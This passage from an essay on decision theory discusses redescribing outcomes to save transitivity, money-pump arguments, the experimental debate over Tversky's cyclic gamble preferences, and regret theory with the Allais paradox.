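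Mamou foresees the reply that Dreier could test every preference that depends on the alternatives. He objects that this would require people to make many imaginary comparisons to count as rational, and that it unfairly shifts the burden of proof from the observer to the chooser. His objection is reasonable if the test is a condition of being rational, but it matters less if an observer uses the test to gather evidence, and Mamou accepts that the answers may sometimes be evidence.

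Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too. Herb might sincerely prefer Fiat after declining Renault both to Volkswagen and to Fiat after declining Volkswagen. Dreier would then have to call him rational, though Filipović thinks his preferences look just as circular as before. But if Herb wants only a high return, he should be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes, because the shares pay the same whatever he turned down, and so he fails the test. If he isn't indifferent, he wants something besides money. That makes him a strange investor, and he may do badly, but his preferences no longer obviously conflict.

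Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory always assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can claim that home is one outcome or that it is two, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Under decision theory, he is irrational on one description and rational on the other, and a separate theory, not yet written, should determine which description is correct. Filipović replies that this only moves the problem to the separate theory. Someone who ranks an option in two different places usually has a reason, and if everything that matters to her belongs in the description, that reason also entitles her to treat the option as two outcomes. Her interests produce both the ranking and the list of outcomes, so the two will rarely conflict. A theory that overrules her interests could produce conflicts, but it would need to explain which interests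 don't count, as Broome argued.

With gambles, a redescription can be consistent and still fail to describe what the agent prefers. Buchak studies cautious agents, who give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. She had argued that a theorist who tries to redescribe them as maximising expected utility will either split outcomes so freely that almost any utilities and probabilities fit, or be unable to assign utilities consistently. Richard Pettigrew then found a consistent method. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that the method works but objects to the utilities it produces. In one example, a gamble's four possible prizes have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6. Pettigrew's redescription changes these to 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best prize now ranks last. Subtracting 3 from each of the original utilities should change nothing, since the zero point is arbitrary.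 But the redescribed utilities then become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst prize ranks last. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks the redescribed outcomes, these utilities can't represent it correctly.

### A money pump for the redescribed Maurice

Maurice's redescribed preferences are transitive, so he ought to be safe from a money pump. Suppose he has ten pence and a ticket for a mountaineering trip, and a trader offers him swaps one at a time without telling him what comes next.

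| Swap | He gives up | He receives | Because he prefers | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mountaineering and a penny | Rome | Rome to mountaineering | 9p |
| 2 | Rome and a penny | home | home, having declined Rome, to Rome | 8p |
| 3 | home and a penny | mountaineering | mountaineering to home, having declined the mountains | 7p |

Maurice has his mountaineering ticket again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can offer him the same swaps again. If mountaineering is the same outcome for him as it was at the start, he is worse off by his own standards, because he could have refused the first swap and kept the money.

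The trader's third offer, a trip to the mountains, harms Maurice before he answers it. Until then he has his favourite outcome, being at home after declining Rome. The offer makes that outcome unavailable. He can now stay at home as a coward, which he likes least, or pay a penny to go mountaineering. He prefers to pay, but both options are worse than what he had before. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and concluded that falling for it is no evidence of irrationality.

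Filipović thinks Broome concedes too much with this reply. The trader doesn't need to know anything that Maurice doesn't know. If the reason for having transitive preferences is that they protect people from this kind of trade, they should have protected Maurice, and they didn't. A money pump works with things that people can exchange, such as tickets, however finely the customer describes them. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Filipović (2023) argues that Humeans who adopt Mamou's solution must either accept Broome's conclusions or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

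However, the result depends on whether Maurice knows about all three offers in advance. If he does, he can see that accepting home will lead to an offer of the mountains, which he will take. The second swap would therefore take him from Rome to the mountains, so he refuses it. He ends up in Rome, having paid a penny for a holiday he prefers to the one he started with. Even without foresight, he might refuse the second swap if he notices that the first two swaps take him from the mountains to home, and feels that avoiding the mountains in two steps is as cowardly as in one.

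Gustafsson's pump works even on agents with foresight. Suppose Maurice is at home, and the trader offers to let him pay a penny to stay there and hear no more offers. If he declines, the trader will offer him Rome, and if he declines that too, the mountains. Maurice reasons backwards that he would accept the mountains at the end, so he would accept Rome in the middle. His opening choice is therefore between Rome and staying at home for a penny, and he pays the penny.

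Someone for whom home is always the same outcome has now paid for what she could have kept for free by declining all three offers. Maurice hasn't, because declining all three would have left him at home having declined the mountains, and he pays the penny to avoid that. He has lost something only if he doesn't really distinguish the two ways of being at home, or if he thinks that paying to avoid the offer is cowardly too. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* says that, in general, a money pump proves a real loss only if outcomes are coarse enough that past trades don't affect what the agent now prefers.

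Gustafsson considers an agent who takes this defence further. She might say that she refuses the opening offer because she so dislikes paying a penny for A when she could have kept it for free that she would rather have B. He answers that rationality requires her to be indifferent between having A minus a penny with that history and having it without. Under his rule they are therefore the same outcome, and her defence fails. The rule would count Maurice's two ways of being at home as the same outcome only if rationality required him not to mind being a coward, which is much harder to believe.

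### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović prefers not to split staying at home into different outcomes. He proposes describing outcomes as things that people can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives are. If Maurice stays at home, the outcome is home, and what he turned down belongs among his reasons for ranking it as he does. An outcome's history can still matter. In an example Filipović borrows from Dreier, $100 that someone stole is different from $100 that she received as a gift, and that difference doesn't depend on the other options available.

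With outcomes this coarse, Maurice's preferences do form a cycle, and transitivity again rules something out. Filipović avoids calling Maurice irrational by denying that transitivity is a universal requirement. He would let Maurice choose by a different method, such as what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option. If home, Rome and the mountains are all acceptable, Maurice takes whichever comes first. He won't keep switching, and a trader can't sell him swaps, because he already has something acceptable.

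The proposal describes Maurice's preferences as they first appear and doesn't need a list of approved reasons for splitting outcomes, but it does need a way to decide where transitivity applies. Filipović suggests that people can rationally have intransitive preferences when they rank options by two or more characteristics that matter only in some comparisons. This condition fits Maurice, but with a little ingenuity it can be made to fit Herb too. Filipović imagines a version of Herb who counts the Second World War against Italian shares when comparing them with German ones.

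He could exclude Herb with Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality, in which a method of choosing is rational if it performs better than the alternatives in a given environment. Herb wants a high return, so an observer can compare his method with others by what his shares earn. Good performance is harder to define for Maurice, because the obvious measure of a holiday is how much he likes it, and how much he likes a week at home depends on whether he turned down the mountains to have it.

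## Tversky's five gambles and whether people's choices really form cycles

Maurice, Herb and the guest with the cake are all invented. Redescription is only needed for real people if they choose in cycles, and psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether any experiment has shown anyone doing so. The argument goes back to *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably produce exceptions to transitivity, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

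### The experiment

Tversky used five gambles. Each paid a prize with some probability and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

With each step down the list, the chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize in figures but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. It was easy to see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but hard to tell 7/24 of a disc from 8/24. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences in the odds and take the bigger prize, but to choose by the odds when the gambles were far apart on the list.

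Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Eight usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took e over a, and he invited only those eight back. They came once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times within each of the ten possible pairs. He mixed in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

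For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed a cycle. Participant 1, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. All the cycles ran in the direction Tversky had predicted, and five people's cycles were statistically significant by his test. Because he had screened the participants, we can't infer from these figures how common cycles are, even for these gambles.

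Tversky called the rule he had in mind a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares two options on the more important dimension first. If they differ by more than some threshold, she takes the better one, and if they don't, she decides on the second dimension. Suppose she cares most about the odds but ignores differences of 2/24 or less:

| Pair | Difference in odds | She decides by | She takes |
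|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/24 | prize | a |
| b and d | 2/24 | prize | b |
| a and d | 3/24 | odds | d |

She prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a. She has applied one simple rule correctly every time.

### Why cycles are hard to prove

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again. Participant 1 chose gamble a over gamble b 15 times out of 20. So if someone chooses a over c, c over e and e over a once each, one of the three choices may have been a slip.

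Tversky therefore counted someone as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x when offered x and y, he tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

P(x, z) is at least 1/2 whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2.

This is a sensible test if people have one fixed ranking and their inconsistent choices come from independent noise, which is the idea behind a random utility model. As long as noise reverses each choice less than half the time, the majority choices follow the ranking and can't form a cycle.

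The test can go wrong if the ranking itself changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She always picks the place nearest to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her rankings of the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C) are:

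| Day | Ranking | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 2/3 of the time | B, 2/3 of the time | C, 2/3 of the time |

A person whose ranking changes from day to day can, on most days, prefer A to B, B to C, or C to A, with each preference holding on a majority of days, even though her ranking is transitive every day. The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with transitive rankings produce a cyclic majority.

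Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition. Suppose that every choice comes from some transitive ranking, but the ranking may vary from one choice to the next. They call this a mixture model. Whenever the chooser ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. She must do both of the first two at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time, so P(x, z) has to be at least that large. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

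P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit, so no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages.

A person whose ranking changes can still be money-pumped, even if each ranking is transitive. Suppose a student holds a ticket for gamble A and will play whichever ticket she has at the end of an hour. During the hour, her ranking becomes C, A, B, then B, C, A, then A, B, C. A trader who guesses her ranking each time can sell her C, then B, then A again, for a penny per trade. She has then paid three pennies for the ticket she started with. The adviser is safe because her ranking depends on where she is, and each meeting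 is over before the ranking changes.

### The case against Tversky's cycles

Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had also used the wrong distribution for his statistical test. When they corrected it, only one of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Few people noticed the correction; Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. More accurate methods have since raised the number of participants with significant violations to three, according to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024).

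When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants violated it, but only one violation was too large for chance to easily explain. They also examined 107 data sets from other experiments. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, and four out of 107 is no more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But each of these data sets pooled many people's answers, which could easily hide cyclic preferences in a few of them.

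Their own experiment is better evidence. They had 18 unscreened undergraduates each choose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00. The second had gambles with equal expected values, which they thought even more likely to produce cycles. The third had prizes such as 40 movie rentals or seven paperbacks. One person broke the triangle inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third.

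They estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, on average, for patterns drawn at random from all those that break the inequality. But someone can have cyclic preferences and still satisfy it. Suppose she really prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, but noise makes her choose against each preference 35% of the time. Then the left side is 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.95, and she passes the test. With equal noise on all three pairs, she fails only if she chooses in line with her preferences more than two thirds of the time.

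People with transitive preferences can also violate the inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives an example based on work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. Someone always prefers x to y and y to z, and so x to z, but she chooses wrongly 5% of the time on the first two pairs and 25% of the time on the third. The left side is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. She violates the inequality because she finds the third comparison harder than the other two.

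Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) contrasts the mixture model, in which a person draws a new ranking for every choice, with his own "true and error" model. There, a person keeps the same preferences throughout a session, though they may be cyclic and may change between sessions. She also makes errors, at a rate that can differ from pair to pair. If an experimenter asks the same question twice in one session, any disagreement between her answers must come from an error. With an error rate of 10%, the two answers will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so the experimenter can calculate the error rate from how often they disagree. Someone whose preferences really are cyclic should tend to repeat the whole cycle when she answers the questions again, which would seldom happen if the cycle came from errors.

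Birnbaum and his collaborators have mostly not found Tversky's cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) looked for them again in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. *Risky decision making* lists their study and the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues among three recent attempts that did not reproduce the pattern. In separate tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

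### The case for them

Ranyard and colleagues reached a different conclusion by reanalysing Tversky's data together with four later experiments that used his gambles, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Screening had removed 26 of the 116 participants across the five experiments before the main choices. For each of the other 90, they compared models that predict cycles with models that don't. A model that predicts cycles did best for 41 people, or 35% of the original 116. In the three experiments that didn't screen anyone, such a model did best for 31 of 77.

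The results differ a good deal between experiments. The cyclic models did best for 16 of the 30 people in an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, but for only 4 of the 18 in one by Regenwetter and colleagues. The best model for those four satisfies the triangle inequality, so changing rankings could also have produced their choices. Across all the experiments, this is true of 15 in total of the 41 people for whom a cyclic model did best. For the other 26, the best model violates the inequality, and no mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities it predicts.

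In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues also used earlier or separate choices by the same people to predict who would choose in cycles. They predicted cycles for 29 people and found strong support for a cyclic model in 20 of them, compared with only 5 of the other 31 people they could test. This makes it hard to dismiss the cycles as luck, but it doesn't rule out changing rankings. Someone who switches among rankings in the same proportions each week would produce the same majority cycle each week.

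Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to settle the matter by using the time people take to choose. People choose more slowly when two options are close to equally good for them. When noise pushes someone into choosing the option she likes less, it has usually only just outweighed her preference, so mistakes tend to be slow. Now suppose we set a deadline of t seconds and count only the choices she makes before it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that she prefers x to y if, for every t:

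P(she chooses x within t seconds) ≥ P(she chooses y within t seconds)

The preference is strict if x is ahead at some deadline. The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but it doesn't assume that preferences are transitive or that the noise has any particular shape. If the method shows that someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, then no transitive model that meets those two assumptions can explain their choices.

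Suppose the adviser with three rankings values her first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. She picks B over A only on Wednesdays, when B is her first choice and A her last, so those should be her fastest decisions. At short deadlines she therefore chooses B more often than A, even though she chooses A more often overall. As a result, the method does not establish a preference between A and B, and it finds no cycle.

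Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In the first, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. The table gives averages across participants.

| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles for which the method could identify every preference | 21% | 54% |
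| Share of those in which the preferences were cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The unconfirmed violations may be noise or real cycles that the method can't identify. One participant in the smaller experiment had a cycle that the method confirmed. This person took a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of choices, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But they took the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%.

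This is the strongest evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences, but it has two weaknesses. The theorem requires a person's true choice frequencies and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. Someone who chooses one gamble 60% of the time in 20 choices has chosen it 12 times, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The result also assumes that people choose faster the more they prefer one option. If the adviser answered equally quickly every day, A would be ahead of B at every deadline, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The method would then report a cycle even though all the adviser's rankings were transitive.

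A minority of people probably really do have cyclic preferences over gambles like Tversky's. The size of that minority is still uncertain, and we can't infer from these gambles how common such preferences are elsewhere, because Tversky chose them to produce cycles.

### A shortcut or a concern

If the cycles are real, they might come from a shortcut in comparing options or from something the chooser cares about besides the listed odds and prizes. Participant 1's choices give some idea of how this person compared the gambles. The table shows how often they took the gamble with the bigger prize, depending on how many steps apart the gambles were.

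| Steps apart | Took the bigger prize | Prediction of the weighing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

If participant 1 had ignored the odds up to a threshold and then switched to them, the percentage should have dropped suddenly. It fell gradually. Ranyard and colleagues' weighing model, in the last column, assumes that people set the difference in prize against the difference in odds. If the gambles are d steps apart, the model says that

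P(bigger prize) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.52 − 0.98d))

where e is the mathematical constant and the two numbers are the best fit for participant 1. At one step the advantage in prize counts for more, but by three steps the advantage in odds has overtaken it. Of the 41 people whose choices best fitted a cyclic model, the weighing model was the better account for 31 and the threshold rule for 4, with 6 undecided. This may help to explain why Birnbaum found so few lexicographic semiorders. People can choose in cycles without ignoring anything.

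Tversky proved that when people compare options on three or more dimensions, one dimension at a time, and add up the advantages, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight they give each difference is exactly proportional to its size. In his example, a man is buying a car for $2,089. He adds power steering because $78 seems little on top of the price, then a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and other extras. The car ends up costing $2,593, and he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for all the extras.

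Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that the most frequent cycles came from people who accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them in one large one. In their example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for much more money. Tversky's participants cycled in the opposite direction, so overlooking small differences in odds can't be the whole explanation.

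Tversky thought of such methods as useful approximations. Comparing two prizes, or two probabilities, is easier than working out what a whole gamble is worth, and the answer is usually good enough unless someone has picked the options to exploit the method. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. When he gave 36 other students three sets of gambles, 13 showed the pattern he was looking for in the original set, 6 in a set with twice the gaps between the odds, and 8 in a set with lower prizes that were closer together.

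Nothing the participants told Tversky suggests that they saw e as one outcome when the alternative was a and another when it was d, though an observer could still redescribe their choices that way. One participant explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. He didn't mention minding which gamble he had turned down, whereas Maurice knows why home is worse when he has turned down the mountains. The participant also doubted that choosing this way could lead to a cycle, and participants in general were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. In a second experiment, in which students chose between college applicants, Tversky showed one student his own cycles. The student hadn't realised that his way of choosing could produce them and thought he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule, he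 called it a reasonable way to choose.

Other gambles might produce cycles that people would stand by. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lotteries A, B and C are each worth $5 on average. If someone draws a prize from each lottery independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. A person who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle, known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences and errors could explain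 their results too.

If these cycles are real, they are easier to defend than the car buyer's. Someone might well care about not getting less than the other lottery would have paid, and theories of regret predict cycles for a similar reason. An observer could include what the rejected lottery paid in the description of each outcome. To check whether the person cares about it, the observer could offer her the same lotteries without letting her learn what the rejected one paid.

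## Gambles chosen to avoid regret

Someone who turns down a gamble often finds out later what it would have paid. If she expects to regret missing a bigger prize, she may choose partly to avoid that regret. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built regret theory on this idea, and David Bell published a similar theory the same year. In regret theory, the value of a result depends on the prize the person gets and on what the rejected option would have paid in the same state. A state is one way chance might turn out, such as a particular ball coming out of an urn.

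To compare gambles X and Y, we compare their prizes in each state, multiply each comparison by the probability of the state, and add up the results. The person finds X at least as good as Y when

p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙψ(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ 0

Here ψ(x, y) is how strongly getting x instead of y counts in favour of X, and ψ(y, x) is the same number with a minus sign. If ψ(x, y) is the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y), regret theory reduces to expected utility theory. Regret theorists usually assume that large differences count disproportionately, so that missing out by twice as much feels more than twice as bad.

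### Three gambles with the same odds

Suppose a die decides what each of three gambles pays:

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 | £2 | £3 |
| B | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| C | £3 | £1 | £2 |

Suppose also that a shortfall of £1 weighs 1 and a shortfall of £2 weighs 3. If she takes A over B, she falls £1 short in each of the first two columns, which weighs 2 in total. If she takes B over A, she falls £2 short in the last column, which weighs 3. So she prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, she prefers B to C, and C to A.

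Each gamble gives a one-third chance of each of £1, £2 and £3. If outcomes are amounts of money, A, B and C are the same lottery, and an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them. The cycle appears whenever a shortfall of £2 weighs more than 2, and it reverses whenever the weight is less than 2. She is indifferent only if the weight is exactly 2, which fits Tversky's finding that adding up advantages is safe only when the weights are proportional.

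Now redescribe each outcome as "x, having forgone y". If she takes A when the alternative is B, she has equal chances of:

- £1, having forgone £2
- £2, having forgone £3
- £3, having forgone £1

If she takes B instead, she has equal chances of:

- £1, having forgone £3
- £2, having forgone £1
- £3, having forgone £2

The conflict is gone because A is now a different gamble depending on whether she turned down B or C. But B against C and C against A give the same two lists as A against B, so she has faced the same choice three times and decided it the same way each time.

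This redescription is better than the one that made Herb the investor's choices consistent. It meets Baccelli and Mongin's demand that the axioms require the puzzling choices, not merely allow them. If she cares only about what she gets and what she missed, and she prefers A to B, she has to prefer B to C and C to A. If she took A over C, this redescription couldn't make her consistent.

### Pumping a regretful person

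Whether a trader can exploit her depends on which forgone options she counts. Suppose she holds A, and the trader offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, at a penny a swap. She accepts every time if she compares what she has only with the option she has just given up or turned down, and if avoiding the regret is worth more than a penny to her. She ends up with A again, three pence poorer, and the trader can start over. She had forgone nothing before the trader arrived. Each offer makes her worse off as soon as she hears it, as the offer of the mountains does to Maurice, and she pays to limit her regret.

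Suppose instead that she counts everything she has given up or turned down so far. She pays a penny to swap A for C. When the trader offers B, she will have forgone two gambles whichever one she keeps. The three gambles always pay £1, £2 and £3 in some order, so each is equally likely to turn out best, middle or worst. She is now indifferent and won't pay for another swap. If she had known from the start that she would be offered all three, she wouldn't have paid the first penny either.

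In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended their theory to choices among more than two options. They showed that, under the extended theory, someone whose preferences between pairs form a cycle won't be caught in an endless series of trades or pumped into bankruptcy. The result doesn't rule out small losses like the single penny. Counting more options protects her from the trader, but this depends on whether people really regret everything they have passed up, which they don't usually get to decide.

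### Looking for regret cycles

Regret theory also implies cycles among more ordinary gambles. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, credit Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden with showing this in 1991 for a long shot, a safer bet and a sure sum. For example, suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–70 | Tickets 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
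| Long shot | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Safer bet | £6 | £6 | £0 |
| Sure sum | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Let regret be the square of the shortfall in pounds, and add it up over the tickets.

| Choice | Regret from taking each option | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot or safer bet | long shot 30 × 6² = 1,080; safer bet 40 × 4² = 640 | safer bet |
| Long shot or sure sum | long shot 60 × 4² = 960; sure sum 40 × 6² = 1,440 | long shot |
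| Safer bet or sure sum | safer bet 30 × 4² = 480; sure sum 70 × 2² = 280 | sure sum |

So she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the sure sum, and the sure sum to the safer bet. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) reports that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found cycles in roughly 20% of cases, and more in the direction that regret theory implies than in the opposite direction. This imbalance would be harder to explain if the cycles were only careless mistakes by people with transitive preferences.

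But the same choices can be explained without regret. People tend to give an event more weight when the experimenter splits it into two smaller events, even if both lead to the same prize. The table comparing the safer bet with the long shot needs all three columns, so the £6 prize appears twice. In the table comparing the safer bet with the sure sum, the first two columns can be merged, so £6 appears once. The safer bet can therefore look better than the long shot in one table and worse than the sure sum in the other, even to someone who likes the long shot more than the sure sum. She would then make the cyclical choices that regret theory implies without thinking about what she might miss.

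Birnbaum and Schmidt used similar gambles but described each one separately, as a container of tickets, so participants couldn't match the prizes state by state. They also asked every question more than once. In their first set of gambles, 76 of 127 students gave the same pattern of answers twice in the first round, and only two of those 76 patterns were cycles, one in each direction. This is weak evidence against regret theory, because the experiment was designed to find the opposite cycle and the gambles had no shared states in which participants could compare prizes. The result does suggest that people rarely choose in stable cycles among gambles of this type when the prizes aren't presented for state-by-state comparison.

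Baillon and colleagues ran a more direct test. Earlier experimenters had given everyone the same gambles, but gambles that produce a cycle in one regretful person may not produce one in another. Baillon and colleagues therefore measured how each of 54 students weighed differences between prizes, and used those measurements to design gambles for that student.

They started by finding the amount x that made a student indifferent between these two gambles:

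- a 1/3 chance of x and a 2/3 chance of €11
- a 1/3 chance of €20 and a 2/3 chance of €16

The step from €20 to x then just makes up for the €5 lost in the other states. The experimenters replaced €20 with x and repeated the question until they had six amounts separated by steps that counted equally for that student. On average the amounts were €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40. Further questions measured how the student weighed differences of other sizes. Four students' answers suggested confusion. Of the other 50, 35 gave disproportionate weight to large differences, as regret theorists assume.

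Each student then chose among 14 sets of three gambles. With the average amounts, one set looks like this, and each column has a probability of 1/3:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €75.60 | €75.60 | €45.50 |
| B | €45.50 | €90.40 | €60.90 |
| C | €60.90 | €60.90 | €75.60 |

A is two steps ahead of B in one column and one step behind in the other two. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A. The three gambles on the die have this structure, so those 35 students should have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

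Few students chose in a cycle. The share ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the set and averaged about 10%, with only 4% cycling in the direction that regret theory implies and 6% in the opposite direction. When the experimenters repeated choices from this part of the experiment, the students changed their answers 27% of the time. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in every choice, people with transitive preferences who changed their answers that often would choose in a cycle about 13.5% of the time, so mistakes alone could explain all of these cycles. Baillon and colleagues also simulated 120,000 people who choose to avoid regret but make mistakes. Cycles appeared more than 25% of the time in every version of the simulation, and about half the time in the more realistic ones.

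One result favoured regret theory. Among the students who departed most clearly from proportional weights, those who gave more extra weight to large differences chose in the predicted cycle more often. But none of these students had more than three cycles in 14 sets.

Baillon and colleagues consider whether students switched to simpler methods of choosing because the three-prize gambles were harder than the two-prize gambles used for measurement. Each student also had only a 10% chance of playing a gamble for money, which may have left them little to regret. Still, this is the best test of regret cycles described here, and its results count against regret theory. The students' choices fitted prospect theory better, though not perfectly. In prospect theory, the weight of a prize depends on its rank among the prizes in the same gamble, and the rejected gamble has no effect.

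### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous objection to expected utility theory in 1953. It involves two choices, and drawing a ball from an urn of 100 can decide the outcome of each. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Choice | Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | Mixed gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
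| 2 | 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% chance of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in choice 1 and the 10% chance of 500 million in choice 2. No utility function over money allows this combination. Preferring the certain 100 million requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(100)

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

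0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Adding 0.89u(0) to both sides then gives the condition for preferring the 11% chance of 100 million.

Allais's choices also violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some states, replacing that result with another in both options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Allais's two choices differ only on balls 12–100, where both options pay 100 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2.

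Allais meant his example as an argument about what is reasonable, while Savage regarded such choices as errors to correct. Allais justified his choices partly by arguing that the certainty of 100 million is worth having, however small the chance of getting nothing from the gamble. He also argued that a 1% chance of nothing feels different when it is the only risk than when it raises an 89% chance of nothing to 90%.

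Some philosophers use these reasons to redescribe the outcomes. If someone takes the mixed gamble in choice 1 and draws ball 11, she has given up a guaranteed fortune, so her outcome is "nothing, with regret". If she takes the 10% chance of 500 million in choice 2 and draws ball 11, she would probably have won nothing anyway, so her outcome is just "nothing". On this description, the two choices differ in more than the shared result on balls 12–100, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply and she hasn't violated it.

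Baccelli and Mongin had this redescription in mind when they complained that theorists split only the outcome that causes trouble. Someone who takes the certain 100 million and then draws one of balls 1–10 has missed 500 million, and presumably regrets that too. Baccelli and Mongin therefore ask what happens when regret is added to every cell of the table.

### Regret or disappointment

One rule for avoiding regret is to take the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 12. The possible regrets are then:

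| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain, or 11% chance of 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed gamble, or 10% chance of 500 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The regrets in choice 1 and choice 2 are identical, so someone who takes the certain 100 million in choice 1 to avoid regret also takes the 11% chance of 100 million in choice 2. Allais would make the first choice but not the second. More complicated regret rules give the same result if they compare the options state by state. On balls 12–100 the two options pay the same, whether that is 100 million or nothing, so there is nothing to regret. These rules satisfy the sure-thing principle, so they can't explain Allais's choices.

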